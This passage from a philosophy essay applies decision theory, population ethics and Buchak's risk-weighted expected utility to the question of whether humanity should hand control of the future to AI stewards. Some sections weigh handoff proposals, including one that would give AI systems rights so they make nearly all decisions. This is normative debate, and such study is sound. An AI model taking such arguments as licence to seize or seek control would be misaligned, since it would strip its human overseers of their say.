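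That assumption is doubtful for a handoff. People may not know whether a certain way of training AI systems gives the systems good values, and the answer may be a general fact about learning that is the same in every galaxy. Suppose the results of choosing A in any two civilisations have a correlation of 0.25. A's standard deviation is about 46 in one civilisation, and the standard deviation of the average over infinitely many would still be about 23, so a risk-averse person would still have some reason to worry, though less than before.

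Wilkinson notes that people who find risk neutrality absurd can also treat the argument as a reason to reject evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists needn't accept the argument, since choosing A here wouldn't cause anyone in another galaxy to choose A.

Averaging also requires that the options have expected values. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the evidence about the future supports something like a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that it has no expected value. The average of a thousand independent draws from a Cauchy distribution is as spread out as a single draw, so repeating the gamble wouldn't make the average result any more certain. Wilkinson proposes a way to extend expected value theory to such cases, but also finds in them a new argument for risk aversion. The problem can arise if there is no limit to how good or bad a future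 could be, but not on a scale that limits every future to values between −100 and 100.

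## How theories of value change the comparison

The numbers in the example of H and A measure how good each future is. Suppose they measure total welfare instead, meaning all the happiness in a future minus all the suffering. On the total view this changes nothing, but on other theories the ranking of H and A can reverse, even though their possible outcomes stay the same.

### Value that levels off

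In bounded total utilitarianism, value rises with total welfare but never passes an upper limit. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the formula V = f(Σvᵢ), where vᵢ is the welfare of individual i and f always increases but flattens out below that limit.

Cases like Common-sense utopia make a ceiling on value appealing. In this future, a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives on Earth or nearby. They are free and at peace, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. MacAskill and Assadi report that, by their own intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving this one up for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. If extinction is worth 0 and people should rank options by expected value, then no future is more than a thousand times as good as Common-sense utopia. The total view rules this out, because roughly 10²² star systems are within reach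 and Common-sense utopia uses one.

The case supports a ceiling only for people who already rank options by expected value, since others might refuse the gamble out of caution.

One simple value function with a ceiling is V = 1 − e^(−w/c), where w is total welfare and c determines how fast value levels off. Value approaches 1 as welfare grows, and a future with welfare c has a value of about 0.63.

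| Total welfare | Value if c = 50 | Value if c = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| −40 | −1.23 | −0.22 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| 90 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| **Expected value of H** | 0.44 | 0.138 |
| **Expected value of A** | 0.30 | 0.147 |

H is better when c is 50, A is better when c is 200, and they are equally good when c is about 139. At that value, the best feasible future, with a welfare of 100, gets about halfway to the ceiling. So H is the better choice for anyone who thinks the best feasible future would get much closer to the ceiling.

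The curve also changes which outcome contributes most to A's variance. More than half of the variance in welfare came from the outcome of 90, but with c at 50, about two-thirds of the variance in value comes from the outcome of −40, because the curve compresses the good outcomes and stretches the bad one.

A person who picks H for this reason still ranks futures by expected value, so they are neutral about spread in value. They avoid spread in welfare only because they think extra welfare matters less in a future that already has a lot. But they must reject part of Harsanyi's argument, because on their view a single coin toss that decides everyone's fate is worse than separate tosses that give each person the same chances.

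### Limits on how bad a future can be

The curve in the table has an upper limit but no lower limit. With c at 50, no future can score above 1, while a future with a welfare of −200 scores about −54. A theory with this shape can imply that survival isn't worth the risk. MacAskill and Assadi point out that if Common-sense utopia is already close to the upper limit, a future that used every reachable star system to produce suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good.

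Adding a floor avoids that result but leads to strange choices between bad futures. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(w/50), has both a floor and a ceiling, at −1 and 1. On this curve, a guaranteed welfare of −50 scores −0.76, which is worse than a coin toss between 0 and −100 (−0.48) or even between 0 and minus one million (−0.5). Once things are bad enough, making them worse barely lowers the score, so any chance of escape looks worth taking. Baker (2024) notes in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that a curve of this kind makes people risk-averse about good outcomes and risk-seeking about bad ones.

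Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical of a floor, because each extra year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad than the one before. MacAskill and Assadi's test case is a solar system full of beings in agony. Someone could let this happen, or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly or make the agony ten times as large. If ten times the suffering is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when the chance of a painless end is above 90%. If there is a floor just below the original catastrophe, a very small chance is enough.

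A theory with a ceiling also needs a rule for futures that contain both happiness and suffering. One rule subtracts the suffering from the happiness and then applies the curve to the result. Another applies the curve to each separately and then adds the two scores. Suppose A's best outcome contains 190 points of happiness and 100 of suffering. Under the first rule, with c at 50, the net welfare of 90 scores 0.83 as before. Under the second, the happiness scores 0.98 and the suffering −6.39, so A's best outcome counts as very bad, with a total score of −5.41.

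MacAskill and Moorhouse find the second rule more natural, but it makes a good future extremely fragile. If Common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the ceiling, and the curve is symmetrical for happiness and suffering, a civilisation spread across all 10²² stars would lose half its possible value if a single star's worth of resources went to producing suffering. The first rule has the opposite fault. A million galaxies of suffering, with just enough happiness elsewhere to cancel it, would be equal in value to extinction, and adding one solar system of happy people would make that future close to ideal.

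These choices matter more for larger futures. A civilisation that spreads across many galaxies will probably contain some suffering, whoever leads it. If an AI-led future is likely to be bigger, the second rule counts against it even when nearly everyone in it is happy.

### Welfare elsewhere in the universe

A bounded theory can make the choice between H and A depend on beings neither future would affect. If value means the value of the whole universe, w must include the welfare of past generations and any alien civilisations. Beckstead and Thomas consider it a drawback of such theories that remote events no one can influence can change which action is best. MacAskill and Assadi call the idea absurd.

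The curve 1 − e^(−w/c) doesn't have this problem. Adding the same amount to every total multiplies each e^(−w/c) by the same number, so H and A keep their order.

| Curve | Welfare elsewhere | Expected value of H | Expected value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(w/50) | 0 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| tanh(w/50) | −100 | −0.88 | −0.65 |
| w/(w + 50) | 0 | 0.37 | −0.06 |
| w/(w + 50) | 1,000 | 0.9537 | 0.9539 |

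On the first curve, H is better if the rest of the universe is empty. A is better if there is a lot of suffering elsewhere, because all of H's outcomes are then near the floor and only A offers a decent chance of an outcome well above it. On the second curve, A becomes better once there is plenty of happiness elsewhere.

A large universe doesn't by itself bring bounded theories into line with the total view. *Beyond Existential Risk* and MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay both make the argument, illustrated in the last row, that in a vast universe someone with a bounded theory should act much like someone who simply adds up welfare. Humanity can change the total only slightly, and a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is close to a straight line. The argument works for w/(w + 50), which gets straighter as the total grows, but not for tanh(w/50), because the high end of that curve looks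 like 1 − e^(−w/c) and stays just as curved however much happiness exists elsewhere.

A theory could avoid all this by placing the ceiling on the difference humanity makes and ignoring everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that such a theory can violate first-order dominance: it can rank one option above another even when the second gives the universe as a whole better chances at every level of value. Someone who cares about how good the world is, and not about humanity's contribution to it, would have no reason to accept that ranking.

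### Crowded futures of modest lives

The theories so far have all started from total welfare. *Population ethics*, an introductory article on how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people, lists several alternatives to the total view. Under critical-level theories, adding a life is an improvement only if its welfare is above some positive level. On person-affecting views, there is no reason to add happy lives for their own sake. Variable-value theories resemble the total view when the population is small and give more weight to average welfare as the population grows.

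A small example shows how much these theories differ. A crowded future has 1,000 lives with a welfare of 2 each (6 points of happiness minus 4 of suffering). A smaller future has 100 lives with a welfare of 10 each (11 points of happiness minus 1 of suffering). Ten people who are already alive will live in either future, with the same welfare as everyone else there.

| Theory | Crowded future | Smaller future |
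|---|---|---|
| Total view | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Critical level of 1.5 | 500 | 850 |
| Critical level of 3 | −1,000 | 700 |
| Person-affecting view that counts only the ten | 20 | 100 |
| Total view with suffering counted four times | −10,000 | 700 |

The crowded future is better than the alternative on the total view, and worse but still acceptable with a critical level of 1.5. With a critical level of 3, it is worse than an empty world, even though everyone in it has a life worth living. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about ideal futures. The best possible world on the total view might be bad on a critical-level theory, and the best one on a critical-level theory might have only about 1% of the value possible on the total view.

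Suppose an AI-led future has an even chance of being crowded or small. On the total view, the standard deviation of its value is 500 points. With a critical level of 3, it is 850. With a critical level of about 1.11, the two outcomes are equally good, so the standard deviation is zero. Anyone who calls this future unpredictable is therefore relying on a theory of value as well as a forecast.

Each theory has counterintuitive implications. The total view implies the Repugnant Conclusion: for any number of excellent lives, some larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) describes a more extreme version, in which a billion galaxies of bliss are worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus enough lives barely worth living. Critical-level theories avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but imply that adding people who are glad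 to be alive can make the world worse. On a person-affecting view that counts only the ten, giving later generations wonderful lives is no better than giving them terrible ones, so many versions add a reason against creating miserable lives.

If suffering has priority over happiness, the comparison depends on how much more it counts. In the example, the crowded future is worse than nothing if suffering counts more than one and a half times as much as happiness, and the smaller future is worse than nothing if suffering counts more than eleven times as much. After allowing for uncertainty about the right theory, MacAskill puts the weight between four and ten. People who give suffering a much higher weight would judge almost any large civilisation by how much suffering it contained, and would often prefer whichever future was smaller.

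Some of the intuition behind these weights may come from human biology. *Beyond Existential Risk* observes that it is much easier to cause a person terrible pain than intense joy. This is because we evolved from animals that could lose every chance of having offspring in a few minutes, but could not gain nearly as much in the same time. Beings with a different origin might be capable of joys as great as their worst pains. This is a reason not to assume that digital minds would suffer more easily than they flourish, though it doesn't show that joy and suffering matter equally.

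### Futures full of copies

Welfare totals also leave out how varied the lives are. A civilisation that could build digital minds could search for the design that produced the most welfare from a given amount of energy, then copy it until the energy ran out. According to Forethought, nearly every existing theory implies that this is the best use of the resources. *The Saturation View* proposes a theory on which each experience adds less value when many similar ones already exist, so copying a single design would not be the best use.

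A toy version of the idea assigns each kind of experience a value of 1 − e^(−w/10), which levels off as its welfare, w, increases, and adds up the results. A future with 90 points of welfare, all from copies of one blissful moment, is worth 1.0, while a future with 40 points divided equally among four very different kinds of happy experience is worth 2.5. If A's best outcome consists of copies and H's contains varied human lives, H could be better even with less than half the welfare.

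The main argument against valuing variety starts with a world where everyone's life is excellent and different. If each person's welfare were raised to the level of the best-off person, the new world would be better for nearly everyone and worse for nobody, so it seems better overall. It would also have the same welfare levels as a world of identical copies of the best-off person. If only welfare levels matter, the world of copies is as good as the improved world, and therefore better than the original. Defenders of variety have to deny that only welfare levels matter. *The Saturation View* supports that denial by arguing that most people, given an enormously long life, would choose many kinds of wonderful experience over one perfect experience on repeat, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored.

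Valuing variety doesn't clearly favour human stewards over AI ones. An AI steward that valued variety could create far more kinds of life than people have ever lived, while a human dictator might fill the galaxy with copies of one person.

### Whether digital minds count

All of these calculations assume that the beings in a future have welfare, but nobody knows whether digital minds would. If consciousness is necessary for welfare and AI systems aren't conscious, a galaxy full of busy, creative and apparently happy machines contains nothing good or bad. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future's value to a product of several factors, and consciousness would be one where a very low score makes the whole product very low, however high the others are.

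An AI-led future might contain no people and have a welfare of 60 if its digital minds are conscious and 0 if they aren't. Someone who knew every physical fact about this future in advance could still think there was a 50% chance that the minds were conscious. For that person, its welfare would have an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 30. H has the same average but a standard deviation of 10. Adding more digital minds wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, because the same answer probably applies to all minds of the same design. If people contributed 10 of the 60 and digital minds the other 50, welfare would be either 60 or 10, and the standard deviation would fall to 25.

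If all of A's welfare belongs to digital minds, a 50% chance that they aren't conscious halves A's expected value from 37 to 18.5, well below H's 30. A's standard deviation also falls, from about 46 to 37, because the outcome of −40, which comes from cruelty to digital minds, becomes 0 if they feel nothing. As a multiple of the average, however, the standard deviation rises from about 1.2 to 2. Someone who switches to H after this calculation can justify the choice by the lower average alone.

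The same doubt affects human-led futures that use digital workers. Suppose people have a welfare of 40 and rely on an enormous AI workforce, which has no rights and would have a welfare of −80 if it were conscious. At even odds of consciousness, this future is worth either 40 or −40, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 40. To the people living in it, it might look like one of the better human-led futures, because they would be rich and free and might never find out whether the AIs were conscious.

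One reason Bentham's Bulldog gives for a handoff is that continued human control could deprive digital minds of a say. Critics object that a handoff would deprive people of theirs, but the digital minds could be far more numerous. One of the handoff methods Bentham's Bulldog finds most promising is to give AI systems economic and political rights, after which they would make nearly all decisions because there would be so many of them. If the systems are conscious, this extends a familiar liberal principle. If they aren't, it transfers control of the future to voters who can't benefit from it, and the people who can benefit would depend on how those voters chose to treat them.

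An AI-led future could mistreat digital minds too. An AI steward that maximised profits would have no more reason than a human employer to care whether its workers suffered. The safeguard is a steward, human or AI, that takes seriously the question of whether digital minds suffer and can act on the answer.

Knowing that digital minds were conscious wouldn't settle how much welfare they had. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a being that wants a wonderful life far more intensely than any person does. If welfare consists of getting what one wants, this being might get far more welfare from that life than a person would, or it might get less from an ordinary good life. Observing its behaviour wouldn't obviously show which was true.

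### Uncertainty about facts and about values

Philosophers use "moral uncertainty" or "normative uncertainty" to mean doubt about questions of value, such as whether a machine's happiness would matter as much as a person's. Whether the machine has experiences at all is, on most views, a question of fact, though there is no agreed test for it. *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian, 2021) illustrates normative uncertainty with the example of parents who know all the relevant facts about a decision and still wonder how much their child's autonomy matters.

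Moral uncertainty can make the value of a future very uncertain even when the facts are known. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to the total view and 40% to the theory with a critical level of 3, and measures both in units of welfare. The crowded future is then worth 2,000 or −1,000, with an average of 800 and a standard deviation of about 1,470. The smaller future is worth 1,000 or 700, with an average of 880 and a standard deviation of about 147, a tenth of the crowded future's.

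Dietrich and Jabarian show that the usual advice to maximise expected value doesn't settle whether a person who dislikes spread in outcomes should also dislike spread between theories of value. There are four ways to take the expected value, and they don't all give the same answer. In the paper's example, a person divides their confidence equally between two theories. Both theories are cautious, so an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth 1 on each of them instead of 2. One option has a known result, which is worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The other option is an ordinary gamble whose possible results are worth 4 and 0 on both theories.

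| What the person averages | Known result, disputed value | Uncertain result, agreed value |
|---|---|---|
| Each theory's value for the option (the standard method) | 2 | 1 |
| Each theory's value for the final results | 2 | 2 |
| Each theory's value for the overall chances of 4 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| For each result, the theories' values for the chances of 4 and 0 that moral doubt leaves | 1 | 2 |

The standard method applies a penalty for uncertainty about facts but not for uncertainty about values. A cautious person using it would prefer a future that is certain to be crowded, but has an even chance of being morally worthless, over one with the same odds of success by standards nobody disputes. A Paris School of Economics summary of an earlier version of the paper describes this as overruling people's own beliefs about the right attitude to risk.

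One argument for the standard method is that when the outcome is known, the option isn't a gamble under either theory. It is worth 4 under one and 0 under the other, so neither gives a reason to deduct anything for risk. But the person choosing doesn't know which theory is right, and it is hard to see why caution shouldn't apply to that doubt too. If a handoff fills the galaxy with worthless lives, the loss is the same whether people misjudged the machines or misjudged what makes a life worth living. So the method that treats doubt about outcomes and doubt about value alike seems better for someone who is sure that caution is correct.

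Baker points out that anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure whether to be risk-averse in moral matters, and if so how much. A person can't settle that doubt by being cautious, because that would already assume they should be cautious. Baker says there isn't yet a theory of how to choose in this position.

### The problem of a common scale

Averaging across theories requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can decide the result. In the example with a 60% chance of the total view, the smaller future came out ahead by 880 to 800. If the critical-level theory's numbers were half as large, the crowded future would come out ahead by 1,000 to 740. Halving them reduces that theory's weight relative to the total view, but doesn't change how it ranks any gamble.

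Those two theories have a natural common unit because they agree on how much good it does to make an existing person happier. Other pairs of theories have less in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a person who divides their confidence equally among three theories. One has no limits on value, one has both a ceiling and a floor, and one has only a ceiling. The person must choose between a safe option that will very probably lead to Common-sense utopia and a riskier option with a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

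One method assumes that the distance between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on every theory, and sets it at 1. On that scale, the worst feasible future is worth −10,000 on the theory with only a ceiling and −1 on the other two. If the dystopia is that bad, the safe option has an average value of about 0.5 and the riskier one about −333. Another method compares the theories in pairs. The theory with no limits and the theory with only a ceiling both add up suffering without limit, so perhaps the worst future is equally bad on both. In that case, all the values on the unlimited theory must be multiplied by 10,000, which makes the safe option worth about 170 and the riskier one about 1,670. Both calculations use the same probabilities and the same confidence in each theory.

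MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first method because it depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, the discovery should have cut the influence of unlimited theories on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Some philosophers prefer to adjust the theories so that the values each assigns have the same variance across some standard range of outcomes. This gives each theory roughly equal influence, and in the example the two options come out nearly equal. Baker objects that the adjustment hides real differences in how much is at stake.

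Curves that level off can also hide differences in how much is at stake on each theory. In Baker's example, a choice has 100,000 points at stake on one theory and 10,000 on another, and a person gives the first theory a 49% chance and the second 51%. Simple averaging favours the first theory's choice by 49,000 to 5,100. A curve with a ceiling of 100 reduces both stakes to about 100, so the second theory's choice wins by about 51 to 49.

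Another approach is to give each theory seats in an imaginary parliament. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if there are no moral facts, AI stewards could decide as such a parliament would, with seats in proportion to the views people would reach after long reflection. If half of people ended up with the total view, 30% with a person-affecting view and 20% with a critical-level theory, the seats would be divided in those proportions. The members can vote without a common scale for comparing the theories, but if they only vote, a bare majority can overrule a theory on which far more is at stake. If they bargain, the result depends on what each theory's representatives would get without a deal.

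Some comparisons need no common scale because the theories agree. A future full of beings in agony is worse than an empty one on the total view, critical-level theories, theories that give priority to suffering, and every levelling-off curve used here. Someone unsure which of these theories is true can still be confident that replacing A's outcome of −40 with an empty future would improve A. They can't be nearly as confident that replacing the −40 with A's outcome of 10 would, since that outcome might be a crowded future of modest lives.

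## Giving more weight to worse outcomes

A has a 10% chance of an outcome of −40, so someone who ranks futures by expected value multiplies −40 by 0.1. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that a rational person may give that outcome more weight. Expected utility theory uses only utilities and probabilities. Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, also includes how much people care about what happens if things go badly compared with what happens if they go well.

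This attitude differs from thinking that value levels off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk having none. Expected utility theory has to describe both as valuing a second cup less than the first. Two people who choose H could differ in the same way. One thinks a future worth 90 isn't much better than one worth 40, while the other thinks it is far better but still won't risk −40 to get it.

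### How to score an option

To score an option, a person lists its outcomes from worst to best. The option is certain to deliver at least the worst outcome, so that one counts in full. Each step up to the next outcome is an improvement that may or may not happen. The person multiplies the size of the improvement by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is the person's risk function. The function turns probabilities into weights. It gives 0 a weight of 0 and 1 a weight of 1, and a higher probability never gets a lower weight. If the outcomes are u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, the score is

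u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂).

If r(p) = p, the score is the expected value. A risk-avoidant person has a function such as r(p) = p², which shrinks small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. A is certain to be worth at least −40, has a 90% chance of being worth at least 50 points more, and has a 40% chance of being worth another 80. With r(p) = p², it scores −40 + 50 × 0.81 + 80 × 0.16 = 13.3. H scores 20 + 20 × 0.25 = 25. In A's score, the outcome of −40 has a weight of 0.19, nearly twice its probability, and the outcome of 90 has a weight of 0.16, less than half its probability.

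If r(p) = pᵏ, H is worth 20 + 20(0.5ᵏ) and A is worth −40 + 50(0.9ᵏ) + 80(0.4ᵏ). A higher k means more caution.

| k | Value of a 50% chance of 100, otherwise 0 | H | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 37 |
| 1.29 | 41 | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 27.1 | 22.9 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 13.3 |

The preference switches from A to H at about k = 1.29, which reflects quite mild caution. Anyone with a function of this form who would take a guaranteed 40 over an even chance of 100 or nothing should pick H.

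Replacing A's −40 with 0 raises the switching point to about 1.62, so people with a k between 1.29 and 1.62 choose H only because A might be worse than nothing. People with a higher k would choose H even without that danger, because H guarantees at least 20.

Unlike a penalty for variance, this method never lowers an option's score when one of its outcomes improves. When k is 2, raising A's best outcome from 90 to 91 adds 0.16 to its score, compared with 0.4 to its expected value.

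### The Allais choices

The best-known argument for allowing such weights comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In 1953 he described two choices between lotteries, which can be shown as prizes for 100 numbered tickets.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| A 1% risk of nothing | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
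| An 11% chance of a million | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| A 10% chance of five million | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer the certain million to the option with a 1% risk of nothing. Most also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. No set of utilities for the prizes makes both preferences fit expected utility theory. Holding both preferences violates the sure-thing principle, because in each choice tickets 1 to 89 pay the same under both options, and the other eleven tickets offer the same prizes in the two choices.

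Risk-weighted expected utility can fit both preferences. Suppose $5 million has twice the utility of $1 million and r(p) = p². The certain million scores 1, and the option with a 1% risk of nothing scores 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901. In the other choice, the 11% chance of $1 million scores 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million scores 0.02. For this person, a one-point drop in probability lowers the score much more when it starts from certainty than when it starts from 11%.

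The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* lists three ways to respond to the Allais paradox. One can reject expected utility theory, as Buchak does, or call the popular preferences irrational. The third option is to describe the prizes more fully. For example, getting nothing after turning down a certain million might bring painful regret, which makes it worse than getting nothing in a lottery where that was the likely result. This third response has limited force for a choice of steward, because regret would be a tiny part of what was wrong with A's −40 if it came about.

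A separate argument shows that many people's ordinary caution can't come entirely from money mattering less as they get richer. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount at all. Plenty of people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining $1 billion.

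Philosophers dispute whether Buchak's theory explains the Allais choices as well as it seems to. In *No escape from Allais* (2019), Thoma and Weisberg argue that the theory applies only to outcomes described in full, and that it doesn't easily produce the usual preferences when outcomes are described that way. "A million dollars" isn't a full description, because the winner's life could still go well or badly, so even a "certain" million is a gamble. Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) gives two answers to an earlier version of this criticism, and Thoma and Weisberg find problems with both.

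The example of H and A is open to the same criticism, because each number stands for a whole group of possible futures. If the 20 in H stood for an even chance of 10 or 30, H's expected value would stay at 30, but its score with r(p) = p² would fall from 25 to 23.75. So a risk-avoidant person can't safely summarise a group of futures by their average the way a risk-neutral person can.

### Plans that change over time

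The most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's is that people who follow them make plans they later want to abandon. In the earlier example, a natural disaster has a 50% chance of ending civilisation, whoever is in charge. Before knowing whether it will happen, a person with k = 1.27 gives H a score of 11.7 and A a score of 11.5. If the disaster doesn't happen, the scores become 28.3 for H and 28.7 for A. This person plans for a human-led future and then wants to switch to an AI-led one, despite learning nothing new about people or AI systems. They switch because the possibility of disaster had reduced A's chance of being worth 90 from 40% to 20%, and halving a probability more than halves its weight.

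Buchak replies that risk-avoidant people can rationally deal with this in two ways. They can keep to the original plan, which is the resolute choice that Zhao recommends. Or they can use sophisticated choice, which means predicting their later change of mind and picking the best plan that they will actually carry out. The philosopher Rachael Briggs does not accept the theory or the claim that sophisticated choice rescues it, because a sophisticated chooser may have to settle for a plan that looks worse from the start.

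Resolute choice is also harder for a civilisation than for one person. The people who adopt a plan for choosing a steward may not be the ones who carry it out, and their successors might reasonably ask why they should respect an attitude to a danger that has passed. This objection counts against the theory, but it isn't a reason to choose A. The long-run arguments in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* also count against the theory, though they matter less if people choose a steward only once.

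### A challenge to longtermism

Giving more weight to the worst outcomes can lead to conclusions far more disturbing than a preference for H. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are ensuring a long future and making it better. Its model has four possible futures, with value measured in years of extraordinarily happy human life.

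| Future | Value | Probability if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

The long happy future has ten billion people alive at a time for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁹ years of life. The long miserable future has as many people, and their lives are as bad as those in the happy future are good. Pettigrew assumes that the miserable future is a hundred times less likely than the happy one, granting longtermists their belief that human welfare will probably keep improving.

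A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. One lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other raises it by the same amount through a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The other three futures gain or lose probability in proportion to how likely they already were. For a risk-neutral donor, preventing extinction is worth about a billion years of extraordinarily happy life. Saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of less happy life.

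For anyone with r(p) = pᵏ and k above 1.5, the ranking reverses, so that hastening extinction comes first, then doing nothing, then preventing extinction. A person with k = 1.5 isn't extremely cautious, since they value an even chance of 100 or nothing at about 35.

With k = 1.5, the function cuts the weight on the long happy future from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, and raises the weight on the long miserable future from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 7 million. The miserable future gets nearly five times the weight of the happy one, even though it is a hundred times less likely. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so it looks harmful under this weighting.

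Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any probability of extinction in the coming century and for a wide range of effects the donation might have on that probability. Counting animals or digital minds doesn't change the result, because it makes the best future better and the worst future worse. Valuing art and knowledge for their own sake could change it, since a miserable future has no equally bad counterpart to them. But they would have to make the long happy future more than about two and a half times as good when k is 1.5, and about eight times as good when k is 1.6.

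The result is more fragile if the donor can also improve the futures in which people survive. Suppose each charity also doubled the chance of the long happy future and cut the chance of the miserable one to a fifth. Someone with k = 1.5 would then want to prevent extinction, while someone with k = 1.7 would be close to indifferent.

The conclusion depends even more on the assumption that an excellent future is very unlikely, because the function heavily discounts small chances of good outcomes. With the original figures, the order reverses at about k = 1.41. If the long happy future had a 10% chance and the miserable one a 0.1% chance, their ratio would be the same, but the order wouldn't reverse until k was about 3. Someone who thinks an excellent future has a realistic chance can therefore be fairly risk-avoidant and still want humanity to survive.

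Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on the result and stays neutral on what to conclude from it. Many readers will take it as proof that something is wrong with the values or the ethics that went into the model. The argument is aimed at people who think that accepting the longtermist account of what is good commits them to preventing extinction, when that conclusion also requires a view about risk.

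Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even very cautious people have better options than extinction. If the danger is a long miserable future, they can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Moving probability from a miserable future to a mediocre or happy one is better than moving the same amount to extinction, whatever a person's attitude to risk. A peaceful route to extinction is also unlikely to work, because it would require everyone to stop having children. The realistic routes involve war, dangerous technology or environmental collapse, all of which could leave survivors in the kind of future the cautious person wanted to avoid.

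They also find a new problem for the theory. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all civilisations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that they all become utopias, worth 100 each. People on Earth could die out now, leaving a civilisation to develop on another planet. Or they could wait, with a 50% chance of being able to reach that planet and prevent the civilisation from emerging, and die out afterwards in either case. With r(p) = p², the gamble on a single civilisation scores −2, so it is worse than an empty planet. Yet waiting scores −15.5, because adding a middling outcome, in which both planets are empty, reduces the weight on utopia by more than it reduces the weight on dystopia. Someone who weighs risks this way would therefore rather die out now than wait for a chance to prevent a gamble they consider worse than an empty planet.

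### Which steward caution favours

Risk avoidance favours the future in which the worst outcomes are less likely, and the theory doesn't imply that this is the human-led one. In Pettigrew's example of the long miserable future, a small oligarchy enslaves most of humanity, so that future is human-led by the usual definition.

People switch from A to H at k = 1.29, but adding a 5% chance of a cruel dictator to H, as in the earlier example, raises that threshold to about 1.52. If the chance of a dictator were 15% and the chance of a future worth 20 fell to 35%, A would score higher than H at every k of 1 or more.

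Caution can also move someone from human to AI leadership. Suppose a human-led future has an 80% chance of being worth 60 and a 20% chance of lasting tyranny worth −40. A carefully tested AI steward offers a 95% chance of 40 and a 5% chance of −40. The human-led future has the higher average, 40 against 36, so a risk-neutral person picks it. Once k passes about 1.30, the AI-led future scores higher. People switched the other way, from A to H, at almost exactly the same k.

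An appeal to caution therefore makes evidence about how likely each steward is to cause a disaster more important, and can't replace it. With r(p) = p², lowering A's chance of −40 from 10% to 5%, and raising its chance of 10 by the same amount, increases A's expected value by 2.5 points but its score by about 4.6.

### Choosing on behalf of other people

This leaves open whose attitude to risk should decide. The choice of steward affects everyone alive and perhaps trillions of people who aren't born yet, and the people making it may be unusually willing to take risks. Buchak has proposed a Risk Principle for such cases, which Mogensen describes and criticises in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024). Under this principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude to risk if they know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude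 that is still reasonable. Buchak concludes that decisions mainly affecting future people, such as climate policy, should be very cautious.

Buchak suggests that giving the worse half of the possibilities five times as much weight as the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. That means r(0.5) = 1/6, or a k of about 2.58. At that k, H scores 23.3 and A scores 5.6, so the principle clearly favours H in the original example. A still ranks above an empty future, and does so until k reaches about 3.2.

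Pettigrew defends a weaker version with a story about eight climbers on a dangerous mountain, roped together so that if the leader falls, they all fall. The leader must decide alone whether to go on. The climbers agree on how much reaching the top and avoiding injury matter, but five would take the risk and three wouldn't. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and infers that cautious people's attitudes deserve extra weight when a decision could cause serious harm.

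The extra weight has limits. A one-in-a-million chance that somebody would object to a risk shouldn't be enough to rule it out, and a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens think the danger is too great. The rule also doesn't apply where no harm is possible. Someone may book a friend a holiday that could be either good or wonderful, even if the friend would have preferred one that was reliably very good.

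Pettigrew suggests combining people's risk functions into a weighted average, giving more weight to more cautious people. Suppose the eight climbers had to choose between H and A, and that five were risk-neutral while three had r(p) = p². A would win a majority vote. A simple average of their functions gives a near tie, with 28.13 for H and 28.11 for A. If each cautious climber gets double weight, H scores 27.3 and A scores 24.1.

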